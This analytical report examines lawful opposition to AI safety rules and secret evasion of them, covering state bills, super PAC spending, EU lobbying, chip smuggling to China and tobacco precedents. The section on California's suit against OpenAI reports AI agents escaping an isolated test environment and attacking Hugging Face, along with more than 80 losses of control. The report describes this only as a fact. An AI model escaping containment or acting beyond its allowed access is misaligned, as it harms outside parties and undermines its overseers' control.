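The administration also intervened in Utah, where Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had proposed a frontier AI bill similar to California's law. A House committee approved it without dissent. On February 12, 2026, a White House office wrote to the state senate's majority leader calling the bill "unfixable", and the senate did not pass it. The letter helped to stop the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June, Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5 per cent, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

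Industry lobbyists have also fought state bills one at a time, with less success. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, testified against a broad AI bill in Connecticut and then asked the governor to veto it, but he signed it.

### Leading the Future and the defeat of Alex Bores

Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, are among the main backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC network launched in August 2025. It wants light federal regulation that would override state law. A super PAC cannot give money to candidates or plan its spending with them, so it buys its own advertisements for or against them. Leading the Future does this through a Republican arm, American Mission, and a Democratic arm, Think Big, which lets it take part in both parties' primaries.

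The network copied its strategy from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Leicht's *Failing the Future* describes how Fairshake picked a few candidates it considered hostile to crypto, spent heavily against them, and let their defeats frighten the rest of Congress. A group that does this well doesn't need to attack many people, because most legislators will avoid the subject. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for stricter technology laws, accuses Leading the Future of trying to intimidate legislators this way, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

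Leading the Future's most prominent target was Alex Bores, the New York State Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act. Bores ran for Congress in Manhattan and lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Public First, a rival network that favours stricter rules and receives money from the AI company Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei, spent $15 million to support him.

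Leading the Future opposed Bores and he lost, but that is weak evidence that its money beat him. The AI groups together spent almost twice as much for Bores as against him, so he would have won if money alone had decided the race. Attacks may work better than praise, or voters may have preferred another candidate for reasons unrelated to AI. Writing in April, before the vote, Leicht thought that Bores might well lose, but that people would argue endlessly about why, and that a defeat with another plausible explanation does not frighten legislators. He also warned that the attacks were making Bores better known and bringing him donations.

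The victory also cost the network future donations. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, according to an election report carried by NDTV Profit. Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not give again. The campaign punished the RAISE Act's author, but the act remained law, unchanged, so whatever the campaign achieved depends on whether it deters other legislators from writing similar laws.

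Suppose, with invented numbers, that this legislator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that sponsoring an AI bill will provoke a well-funded attack, and a 20 per cent chance that such an attack would cost her the seat. The bill then adds 2 percentage points to her risk of defeat. She may drop it if voters have never heard of the issue, but not if sponsoring it also raises her chances of re-election by 3 points. The strategy therefore works best on issues that few voters know about, and AI stopped being one of those issues in 2026.

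### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. NDTV Profit reported that Leading the Future had a better record of wins than Public First, which had spent more.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own figures |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
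| Won | 41, with two races still undecided | 10 |
| Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Journalists still described the result as a defeat for the industry. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that groups in favour of faster AI development had struggled to turn money into victories. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Both accounts are hard to reconcile with 41 wins out of 48 unless one considers which races were close.

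Many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats, and some had little record on AI. In a hypothetical case where 38 of the 48 had a 97 per cent chance of winning without help and the other ten had a 40 per cent chance, they would win about 41 races even if the network spent nothing. A group can therefore have a high win rate without affecting any election.

The network did badly in close races. Its largest general-election spending supported Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Published totals for that spending range from $4.1 million, reported by NDTV Profit, to $4.8 million, which *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) attributes to a newer super PAC closely linked to the network. Republican candidates in Montana and North Carolina also lost after American Mission had spent more than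 $500,000 supporting them. But many Republicans lost that year in a national swing to the Democrats, so these defeats do not show that the money was useless.

Leading the Future put more of its effort into primaries, where fewer people vote and candidates are less well known. It spent $27.38 million on them, about half of its known total, according to *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* (UA.News). Before the election, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that AI super PACs were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties.

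Public First's lower win rate is also a poor measure of its influence. The group helped elect Wiener and Manny Rutinel, a sponsor of Colorado's original AI law, and both can now write federal bills. Two members who know and care about AI may affect legislation on it more than twenty who accepted help but have no interest in the subject. Both the industry and supporters of tighter rules funded attacks. Guardrails Alliance, another group on the side of tighter rules, spent more than $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez of California and the Republican candidate in Montana, and both lost.

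Winning candidates also don't always do what their backers hoped. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation that the group's funders oppose. Election results are not enough to measure the network's influence. A researcher would need to know how legislators would have voted without it and, above all, what those it never attacked decided not to propose.

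Voters may have done more to change legislators' behaviour than either network. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good, and 56 per cent called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their choice. Much of this anger is about data centres near people's homes, which the frontier safety laws do not regulate. A legislator could satisfy such voters by restricting data centre construction and still oppose mandatory incident reporting.

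### Pre-emption at the end of 2026

At the end of 2026, no federal statute overrides the state frontier laws. The main attempt to write one began with a draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, produced in June (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). That month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze, warning that the industry would use it in court to get state measures struck down.

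In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Risk transparency and incident reporting are the main subjects of the California and New York laws. States could still protect children and regulate the people who use AI systems.

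Trahan changed course after the election. On November 19 she published an outline under which federal law would set a floor, overriding weaker state laws but leaving stricter ones in force. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Obernolte had not agreed to this by the end of the month, and Trahan may go ahead without him. For companies, a floor removes most of the benefit of pre-emption, because they would still have to follow the strictest state's rules.

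The new majorities are too small to pass such a law easily. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill, supporters would need two-thirds of both houses, including at least eleven Republican senators. Opponents need to win at only one of these stages. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed to the 60-vote rule after the election, and it is the best reason to think that the network can still get much of what it wants from Congress. But the same obstacles make it harder to pass a bill overriding the state laws, which stay in force if Congress does nothing.

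### Lobbying in Europe

The European Union's institutions agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, after a late dispute over general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct instead of binding duties for the companies that make these models. Mistral, a French AI company, also lobbied for lighter rules. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, was one of its advisers and shareholders. The final Act kept binding duties but reserved the heaviest for the most capable models, so the lobbying only partly succeeded.

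Companies then tried to delay the rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission publicly refused, but in November it proposed a delay itself. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending law took effect in July 2026 and moved the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The earliest of these duties, which cover uses such as screening job applicants, had been due in August 2026. The law did not move the separate duties on the most capable models.

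Swissinfo's *Empresas de IA intensifican campañas de influencia para pesar en medidas regulatorias* reports that technology companies spent €151 million on lobbying the EU in 2025, 55 per cent more than in 2021. The figure comes from research by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, and covers lobbying on all subjects. It shows that the companies had the means to influence the AI Act, but not that their money delayed the Act's duties. The Commission had another reason to postpone those duties, because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late.

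### What can a hundred news stories establish?

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to catalogue this kind of influence. It uses "regulatory capture" broadly, to cover 27 "mechanisms" in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market power, avoidance of the law, and influence over public debate. The mechanisms range from bribery and retaliation to sponsoring a conference and complaining in public that rules are unfair.

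The researchers tested the list of mechanisms on two sets of news stories. The first contained 25 stories drawn at random from 100 that their own experts had collected. For the second, they searched Google News around the EU's final negotiations and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and got 24,629 results. They kept only Reuters stories, filtered these by title, and sampled 75. Two people read each story separately and marked the mechanisms they saw, then met to settle their differences.

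The team counted 249 instances, 79 in the first set and 170 in the second. Influence over public debate and avoidance of the law were the most common groups. In 49 of the 100 stories, someone also offered a justification, most often that regulation stifles innovation. Only 11 stories, all from Reuters, contained no mechanism.

The readers often disagreed at first. They marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 stories, at least one of the same mechanisms in another 44, and none of the same in the remaining 35. In one case, a reader classed a partnership between Mistral and a German defence company as economic coercion of the government. The team dropped the label after deciding that coercion required an explicit threat. Such discussion can correct mistakes, but readers outside the team might have reached a different total.

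The choice of stories matters even more. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the experts' stories (about ten) and 3 per cent of the Reuters stories (about two), but neither figure measures how common lobbying is. The experts had collected stories about industry influence over regulation, so they naturally found a lot of it. The Reuters figure may be too low, because a private meeting becomes news only when a reporter hears about it.

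Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not measure how much capture occurs or how it affects regulation, and they warn of bias from relying on one news agency. The study does show that journalists have reported a wide range of tactics, and it gives other researchers a list to test. Birhane and colleagues come close to claiming in their conclusion that capture is so extensive that policymakers should treat it as an emergency, but the study cannot support that claim.

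It also contains little evidence of sabotage. Most of the mechanisms it describes are lawful and open. The law-breaking it covers mainly concerns competition, privacy, copyright and labour law, and companies that break these laws usually want to keep their profits rather than destroy the rule.

### The case that the laws were badly made

Opponents have a reasonable answer to the charge that they want no rules. Their best example is Colorado, which replaced its own AI law before courts had ruled on it. They can also argue that Newsom's objections to SB 1047 were not just an excuse to protect the industry, because he signed a frontier safety law a year after vetoing that bill.

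Their most practical complaint is that state laws conflict. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, gives the example of states that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do so. He adds that small businesses suffer most and may withdraw from some states. A company that cannot obey both laws has a strong case for a single national rule. The frontier laws are a weaker example, because they cover a few large developers and New York amended its law to match California's. CCIA also estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that its own economist expects from faster adoption of AI.

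Another objection applies even to a well-drafted law. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would become a chokepoint, where any group threatened by AI could lobby for restrictions. Licensed professionals, for instance, might demand that one of their members review any AI output that competes with their work. This is a good reason to give a regulator narrow powers, but a weaker objection to a duty to report serious incidents, which such groups could do little to exploit.

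Some critics think the largest AI companies don't need to capture the regulator. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that these companies created the rules themselves. Anthropic's support for Public First is consistent with this view. But OpenAI's president helped fund the other side, so large AI companies evidently disagree about whether regulation would help them. A rule that benefits one company can also protect the public.

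### Misleading claims, pressure on critics and weakened agencies

Almost everything described so far fails the fourth test for sabotage, because the opponents were asking someone with authority to change a rule or reject a proposed one. A few episodes are harder to classify.

In June 2024, a letter opposing SB 1047 misleadingly warned that software developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse. Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, organised the letter. An early version of the bill did require developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. But perjury means knowingly making a false statement, so a developer who made an honest mistake about misuse would not have committed it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced the bill, said this publicly, and legislators later removed the provision.

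The letter was deliberate and coordinated, but also public and lawful. Even if its organisers had known that the claim was false, they would have been trying to influence a vote on a bill whose rules were not yet in force. Lies and secret funding damage legislators' decisions, but the legislators still make them, and Wiener answered the claim. It would have been sabotage if the same people had agreed to disable a law in force by sending its regulator false incident reports.

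The second case is pressure on critics. In 2025, while defending a lawsuit brought by Musk over its plan to change its corporate structure, OpenAI served subpoenas (legal demands for documents) on several non-profit groups that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that a sheriff's deputy brought one to his home and that it demanded his private messages about SB 53, which Encode was then supporting in the legislature. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said he also received a sweeping demand.

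OpenAI's Jason Kwon replied that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side in the lawsuit, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating its critics. That is a legitimate question in such a case, but it explains a request for funding records better than a request for messages about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, who then led mission alignment at OpenAI, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great.

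The subpoenas were deliberate and coordinated, but they used a lawful procedure, and recipients could challenge them in court and describe them to the press. Whatever OpenAI intended, they targeted people arguing for a bill rather than the operation of a safety rule. They therefore fail the third and fourth tests, although they may have discouraged small groups with little money for lawyers. The answer would be different if a company secretly threatened employees to stop them from reporting dangers under California's law, because officials there depend on such reports.

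Officials who weaken their own agencies are the most difficult case. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the federal AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to work with industry on voluntary tests and national security risks, and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation. Many safety advocates saw this as an attempt to gut the institute. But the previous administration had created it and no statute required it, so the new administration had the authority to change its purpose, and did so openly. The change therefore differed from the administrative sabotage at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress had established by statute.

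The Justice Department's task force is easier to judge, because its lawyers challenge state laws that they have no duty to administer, and they must persuade a judge. The order's funding condition raises a harder legal question, because Congress decides how to spend federal money. The condition is meant to make states repeal or amend their laws. Even if a court found it unlawful, a legislature that gave in would still have made the decision.

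Quietly ending enforcement comes closest to sabotage. Birhane and colleagues cite reports by Public Citizen, a consumer group, that the Trump administration halted or dropped hundreds of cases of alleged corporate wrongdoing. Agencies drop cases for many ordinary reasons, such as weak evidence or lack of staff, so the number alone is little evidence of sabotage. The evidence would be much stronger if an agency's leaders told staff never to open a case under a particular statute because they wanted the statute to have no effect.

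## Which AI rules have been evaded in secret, and how does the damage compare?

The smuggling of advanced chips into China is the best-measured case of organised lawbreaking against an AI rule. The rule, an American export control, serves national security and competition more than safety. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China, because it considers transferring that much computing power an unacceptable security risk. Officials who enforce the control talk mainly about staying ahead of a rival. In October 2026 John Eisenberg, head of the Justice Department's national security division, promised to protect "the American advantage" in these chips (U.S. Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026).

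The smuggling still bears on safety rules, because enforcing a cap on training compute would mean tracking the same chips. Someone who can hide ten thousand of them from an export inspector might also hide them from a treaty inspector. But the export control is harder to enforce than an international cap in one important way, because selling the restricted chips is legal inside China and smugglers only have to deceive the authorities on one side of the border. If China had signed a treaty and meant to keep it, its own police would be looking for the chips too.

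### The prosecutions

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men with conspiring to divert American AI servers to China. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian server maker, and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers, which were then sent on to China. Prosecutors also allege that Sun helped stage "dummy" servers for a government inspection in December 2025 and lied to the inspector.

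The $2.5 billion that headlines give as the size of the scheme is what the Southeast Asian company spent on servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors have put a firm figure on only part of what reached China, alleging that at least $510 million of servers went there between late April and mid-May 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Patel (2026) in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*. Chang is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which has cut ties with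 all three men. The company said in August, after an independent review, that its current senior management had not known about the alleged scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*.

On October 1, 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a technology company near Los Angeles. A three-count indictment, also unproven, accuses him of smuggling restricted servers worth more than $300 million to China by using false paperwork and shipping them through other countries. An FBI official said that Lui had allegedly sold them to the Chinese government.

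Singapore has made arrests too, detaining three people on suspicion of diverting servers worth $390 million, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2025). One of the American prosecutions was much smaller. It concerned 400 older chips, which the defendants allegedly bought through Janford Realtor, a Florida company that, despite its name, never dealt in property.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and argued that servers weighing nearly two tons are easy to track. Quartz reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, contradicted him. Sun's guilty plea makes Huang's claim untenable, but it shows little about how many chips got through.

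### How Epoch AI estimated the total

Prosecutions cover only the smugglers who have been caught. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 "H100-equivalents" into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of the period. By this measure, the 400 older chips in the Florida case count as 126, while about 80,000 chips in the Supermicro case count as 141,000 because many were a newer, faster model.

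A smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a user in China. Epoch therefore made one estimate from evidence about chips going missing and another from evidence about chips on sale in China, then combined them.

For the missing chips, Epoch listed the cases that prosecutors and journalists had made public in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then increased the result to allow for undiscovered smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of all smuggling had come to light. The model repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity to produce a range of possible totals.

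The estimated total depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. If the public cases delivered 150,000 H100-equivalents to China, and investigators and reporters have found a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is 600,000. It rises to 1.5 million if they have found a tenth, and falls to about 190,000 if they have found four-fifths. Epoch's own results for this half of the work are similar, with a median of 530,000 and a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

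To estimate sales inside China, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sold in a year. *Wall Street Journal* reporters had counted more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoken to 25 of them. Epoch used wide ranges for both numbers, from 204 to 12,000 chips per seller in most periods, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

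Epoch's least secure assumption is the detection rate. Nobody has measured it for chip smuggling, so Epoch drew on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, where it puts detection at 25 and 33 per cent respectively. It argues that these rates fit better than the lower ones for drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but chip smugglers have to hide heavy machines rather than entries in an account, as tax evaders do. Epoch also gives inconsistent uncertainty ranges, 10 to 80 per cent in its main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a note.

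The evidence for the known cases is also weaker than the length of the list suggests. Supermicro and a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed account for 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents, or 89 per cent. The Megaspeed figure comes from a Bloomberg report that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites included only about 86,000. The missing processors are suspicious, but they could be in storage or in another country. Epoch allowed for the possibility that none of them went to China.

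On the sales side, much of the evidence comes from what sellers told reporters, and a dealer looking for customers has a reason to exaggerate his stock. Some of the same chips probably appear in both halves of the estimate, so the halves are less useful as a check on each other than two unrelated sources would be. Epoch combined them by averaging random draws from each, which it acknowledges narrows the range and raises the median, so the final range looks more precise than the evidence behind it.

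Two earlier estimates are close to Epoch's but give it only limited support. CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch modelled its sales estimate on the CNAS method, so a mistake by CNAS could have affected all three.

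Customs records are more independent evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap. Differences in how the two countries record goods that only pass through Malaysia might also explain it, but the gap is so large that it is hard to believe smuggling was trivial.

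Epoch says the true total almost certainly exceeds 300,000. This is slightly too confident, because its estimate from missing chips alone allows for 180,000. Even so, the evidence shows that chip smuggling goes beyond students carrying a few processors in their luggage. By Epoch's median estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI compute.

### Smugglers profit from the rule they break

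Chip smuggling is deliberate, coordinated, and both unlawful and concealed, so it easily meets three of the four tests for sabotage. Whether it meets the fourth depends on what the smugglers wanted.

In every American case described here, the evidence suggests that the motive was money. Jay Clayton, then the US attorney in Manhattan, said that the Supermicro defendants had lied "all to drive sales and generate revenues", according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Bill Essayli, a prosecutor in Los Angeles, accused Lui of risking national security "for profit". Prosecutors have an interest in making defendants look greedy, and no court has yet heard from Liaw or Lui. But neither man seems to have been accused of opposing export controls on principle, an accusation that would have helped prosecutors in a national security case.

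Resale prices are better evidence of smugglers' motives than speeches are. Epoch lists one dealer who bought chips for about $50 million and resold them for more than $103 million, and another who sold $180 million of hardware for $230 million. Nobody would pay such mark-ups if they could buy the chips legally. Smugglers would lose their business if the rule disappeared, so it would be irrational for them to seek its abolition.

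The fake servers in the Supermicro case look more like sabotage, because they were used to deceive an inspector, which interfered with the monitoring itself. If the charges are true, the purpose was still to conceal particular shipments. It would have been sabotage if several distributors had agreed to stage fake servers wherever inspectors went, to make the Commerce Department give up inspecting.

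Buyers may have different motives from sellers. The Chinese government openly opposes the American controls. If it had organised smuggling to make them useless, the operation would meet all four tests. The FBI claims that Lui sold to the Chinese government, but that doesn't show that the government organised smuggling for this purpose, since it could have bought restricted chips simply to use them.

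The effect on the rule depends much less on motive. A smuggled chip performs the same calculations in a Chinese data centre whether the smuggler wanted money or an end to export controls. Evasion on this scale has seriously weakened the American control but not nullified it, since the high prices show that the chips are still scarce in China. At the top of Epoch's range, though, most of China's compute would be smuggled, and it would be hard to say that the control was working.

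Chip diversion might undermine a safety rule more than an export control. An export control can succeed by slowing a rival down, so each chip it stops helps. But a cap meant to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model could fail after a single large diversion, depending on how much compute a secret project would need.

Other kinds of evasion are harder to count. Some foreign developers have used fraudulent accounts to access models that American companies restrict. People like Eric Hartford remove the safeguards from models they download, though this is usually lawful.

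### California's suit against OpenAI

The closest thing to an accusation of sabotage against a major AI developer comes from California. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on November 16.

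The suit alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models, and that its testing is a public nuisance, which in California law means a harm to a whole community. It does not allege that anyone at OpenAI ordered the attack. The state sued under general laws on unfair competition and nuisance, not directly under its frontier AI law. It is asking a judge to order safer testing and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

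IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that California also wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 of these incidents as one violation each by the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court instead counted the people the company misled. The order on testing would probably matter more than either penalty.

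The allegation most relevant to sabotage is in the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which says that OpenAI "thwarted" the state's investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It claims that the company responded to subpoenas with little more than public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The attorney general's office says that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, so nobody outside the company knows the full extent of the problem.

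OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, denied that the company had stonewalled and said it had briefed the attorney general's office several times, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026). He also said it had found no other incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. In a statement to the Associated Press, he complained that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major laboratory had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He added that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

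No court has tested any of these claims. The two accounts of the inquiry conflict less than they seem to, because a company can brief an investigator several times and still withhold the records he asked for.

If the state proves everything it says about the inquiry, the conduct would be deliberate, since nobody redacts documents by accident. It would almost certainly also be coordinated, because a company's lawyers and managers handle its response to a subpoena.

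The third test is harder, because a company that thinks a subpoena asks for too much can object, and the state can then ask a judge to enforce it. If OpenAI said openly that it would not hand over certain records, it was using an ordinary legal procedure, even if its objections were bad. The conduct would meet the test if OpenAI disobeyed a valid demand without a legal excuse, or led the state to believe it had supplied everything. The most damaging figure in the complaint, the 80 losses of control, came from OpenAI itself, which is some evidence against a general plan of concealment.

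Even if the state proved all of these points, the fourth test would not be met. The complaint blames a culture at OpenAI that put growth ahead of safety. Managers in such a culture would withhold records to avoid penalties, protect trade secrets or keep a release on schedule, and would not need California's oversight to fail in general. If they broke the law for those reasons, it was evasion. The test would be met if messages showed executives planning to exhaust the attorney general's staff so that the state would stop investigating AI companies altogether.

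The lawsuit may reveal such messages if they exist. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement before trial might keep that evidence private.

Whatever OpenAI's motives, a successful refusal would do real damage, because officials without a full list of incidents cannot tell whether the reports required by California's frontier law are complete. But the state noticed the gap and took the company to court within two months of serving the subpoena. A company that falsified its records convincingly would be much harder to sue.

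### Two announcements on December 8, 2025

On December 8, 2025, federal prosecutors in Houston announced that a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty to smuggling. They had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The US attorney called such chips the building blocks of AI superiority and integral to modern military applications. The same day, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds.

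Hsu and Nvidia both wanted to sell restricted chips to Chinese buyers. Hsu did it secretly and faced prison. Huang spent months arguing in public that the controls had failed and were helping Nvidia's Chinese competitors, and he made his case to President Trump in person. It is unclear how much he changed Trump's mind, since the administration was also negotiating with China over trade. But Trump had the authority to make the decision, so anything Nvidia did openly to obtain it was lawful opposition.

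Nvidia legally sold China 124 times as much computing capacity as Hsu's shipments provided. Epoch counts 1,776 chips from Hsu's case as having reached China. Nvidia's legal sales came to about 220,000 H100-equivalents and consisted of the H20, a weaker chip it designed to comply with the controls. It made these sales before April 2025, when the Commerce Department began to require a licence for the H20.

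Smugglers as a group delivered three times as much computing capacity as H20 sales did, by Epoch's median estimate. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so Nvidia would have to sell about 660,000 H200s to match the smugglers' total. It may not sell that many, partly because China has its own reasons to refuse them. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Beijing restricted the imports.

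Other people could also respond to the announcements. Members of Congress criticised the H200 decision immediately, and that month Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a bill to let Congress block such sales. Nobody could have debated Hsu's shipments while they were under way. Secrecy also deprives the government of information. Officials know how many chips Nvidia sells to China under licence and who buys them, but the top of Epoch's range for smuggled chips is more than five times the bottom. If a safety regime relied on knowing where large amounts of compute were, this ignorance could be worse than the loss of the chips.

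Evasion can also help a rule's lawful opponents, who may argue that a rule so many people break is not worth keeping. Supporters can reply that the same evidence is a reason to hire more inspectors. Nvidia had the strongest interest in citing smuggling as a reason to drop the rule, but it could not easily do so while its chief executive denied that the smuggling existed.

The comparison below draws mainly on the chip cases and the political campaigns against AI laws, including the election spending. Its figures for evasion come only from discovered schemes, which may have been larger or clumsier than those that went undetected.

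| | Lawful opposition | Secret evasion |
|---|---|---|
| People needed | One president could allow H200 sales, but repealing a statute takes a majority of legislators | A few organisers and brokers for each scheme, and more than 70 sellers across the Chinese market |
| Cost | From almost nothing for a public letter to tens of millions of dollars for a national election campaign | Mark-ups of 28 per cent and more than 100 per cent in two known deals, plus the risk of up to 20 years in prison |
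| Visibility | The decision is public, though the money behind a campaign may not be | Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter comes to light |
| Reversibility | A later government can restore the rule, but cannot recall chips already sold | Police can close down a scheme, but cannot recall chips already in China, and other smugglers may take over |
| Effect on the rule | Can narrow or end it for everyone at once | Leaves it in force but weaker, with about a third of China's compute smuggled at Epoch AI's median |

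## What happened when organised groups set out to defeat safety rules in other fields?

AI rules are so new that nobody knows how a sustained attack on one would end, but there are precedents in other fields. Cigarette companies, a superpower, a carmaker, a group of chemical and foam producers and a crowd of French protesters each worked secretly or illegally against a rule or programme meant to protect people or the environment. Some only wanted to escape the rule for their own gain, so they are less direct precedents for sabotage.

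### The tobacco companies and the World Health Organization

In November 1988 Geoffrey Bible, who ran the international business of the cigarette maker Philip Morris, met its top executives in Boca Raton, Florida, to plan the following year. They listed 26 threats to the industry and ways to counter each one. The anti-smoking programme of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, came first.

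Outsiders learned of the plan only because lawsuits in the United States forced tobacco companies to release millions of pages of internal papers. Tobacco in Australia, an online reference work, links the release to the industry's 1998 settlement with American states. WHO's director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, then asked a committee of outside experts to search the papers for attempts to interfere with WHO. The committee's WHO report, *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (2000), describes a campaign that began around the end of the 1970s and lasted well into the 1990s. Several companies took part, above all Philip Morris and British American Tobacco (BAT). The committee did not count the people involved, but they included executives in several regional offices, staff of industry associations and paid consultants around the world.

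The tobacco companies' motive was profit. They feared that developing countries, where much of their tobacco grew, would join WHO in a worldwide campaign against smoking. An industry consultant proposed winning over as many of these countries as possible, along with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which had long supported tobacco growing.

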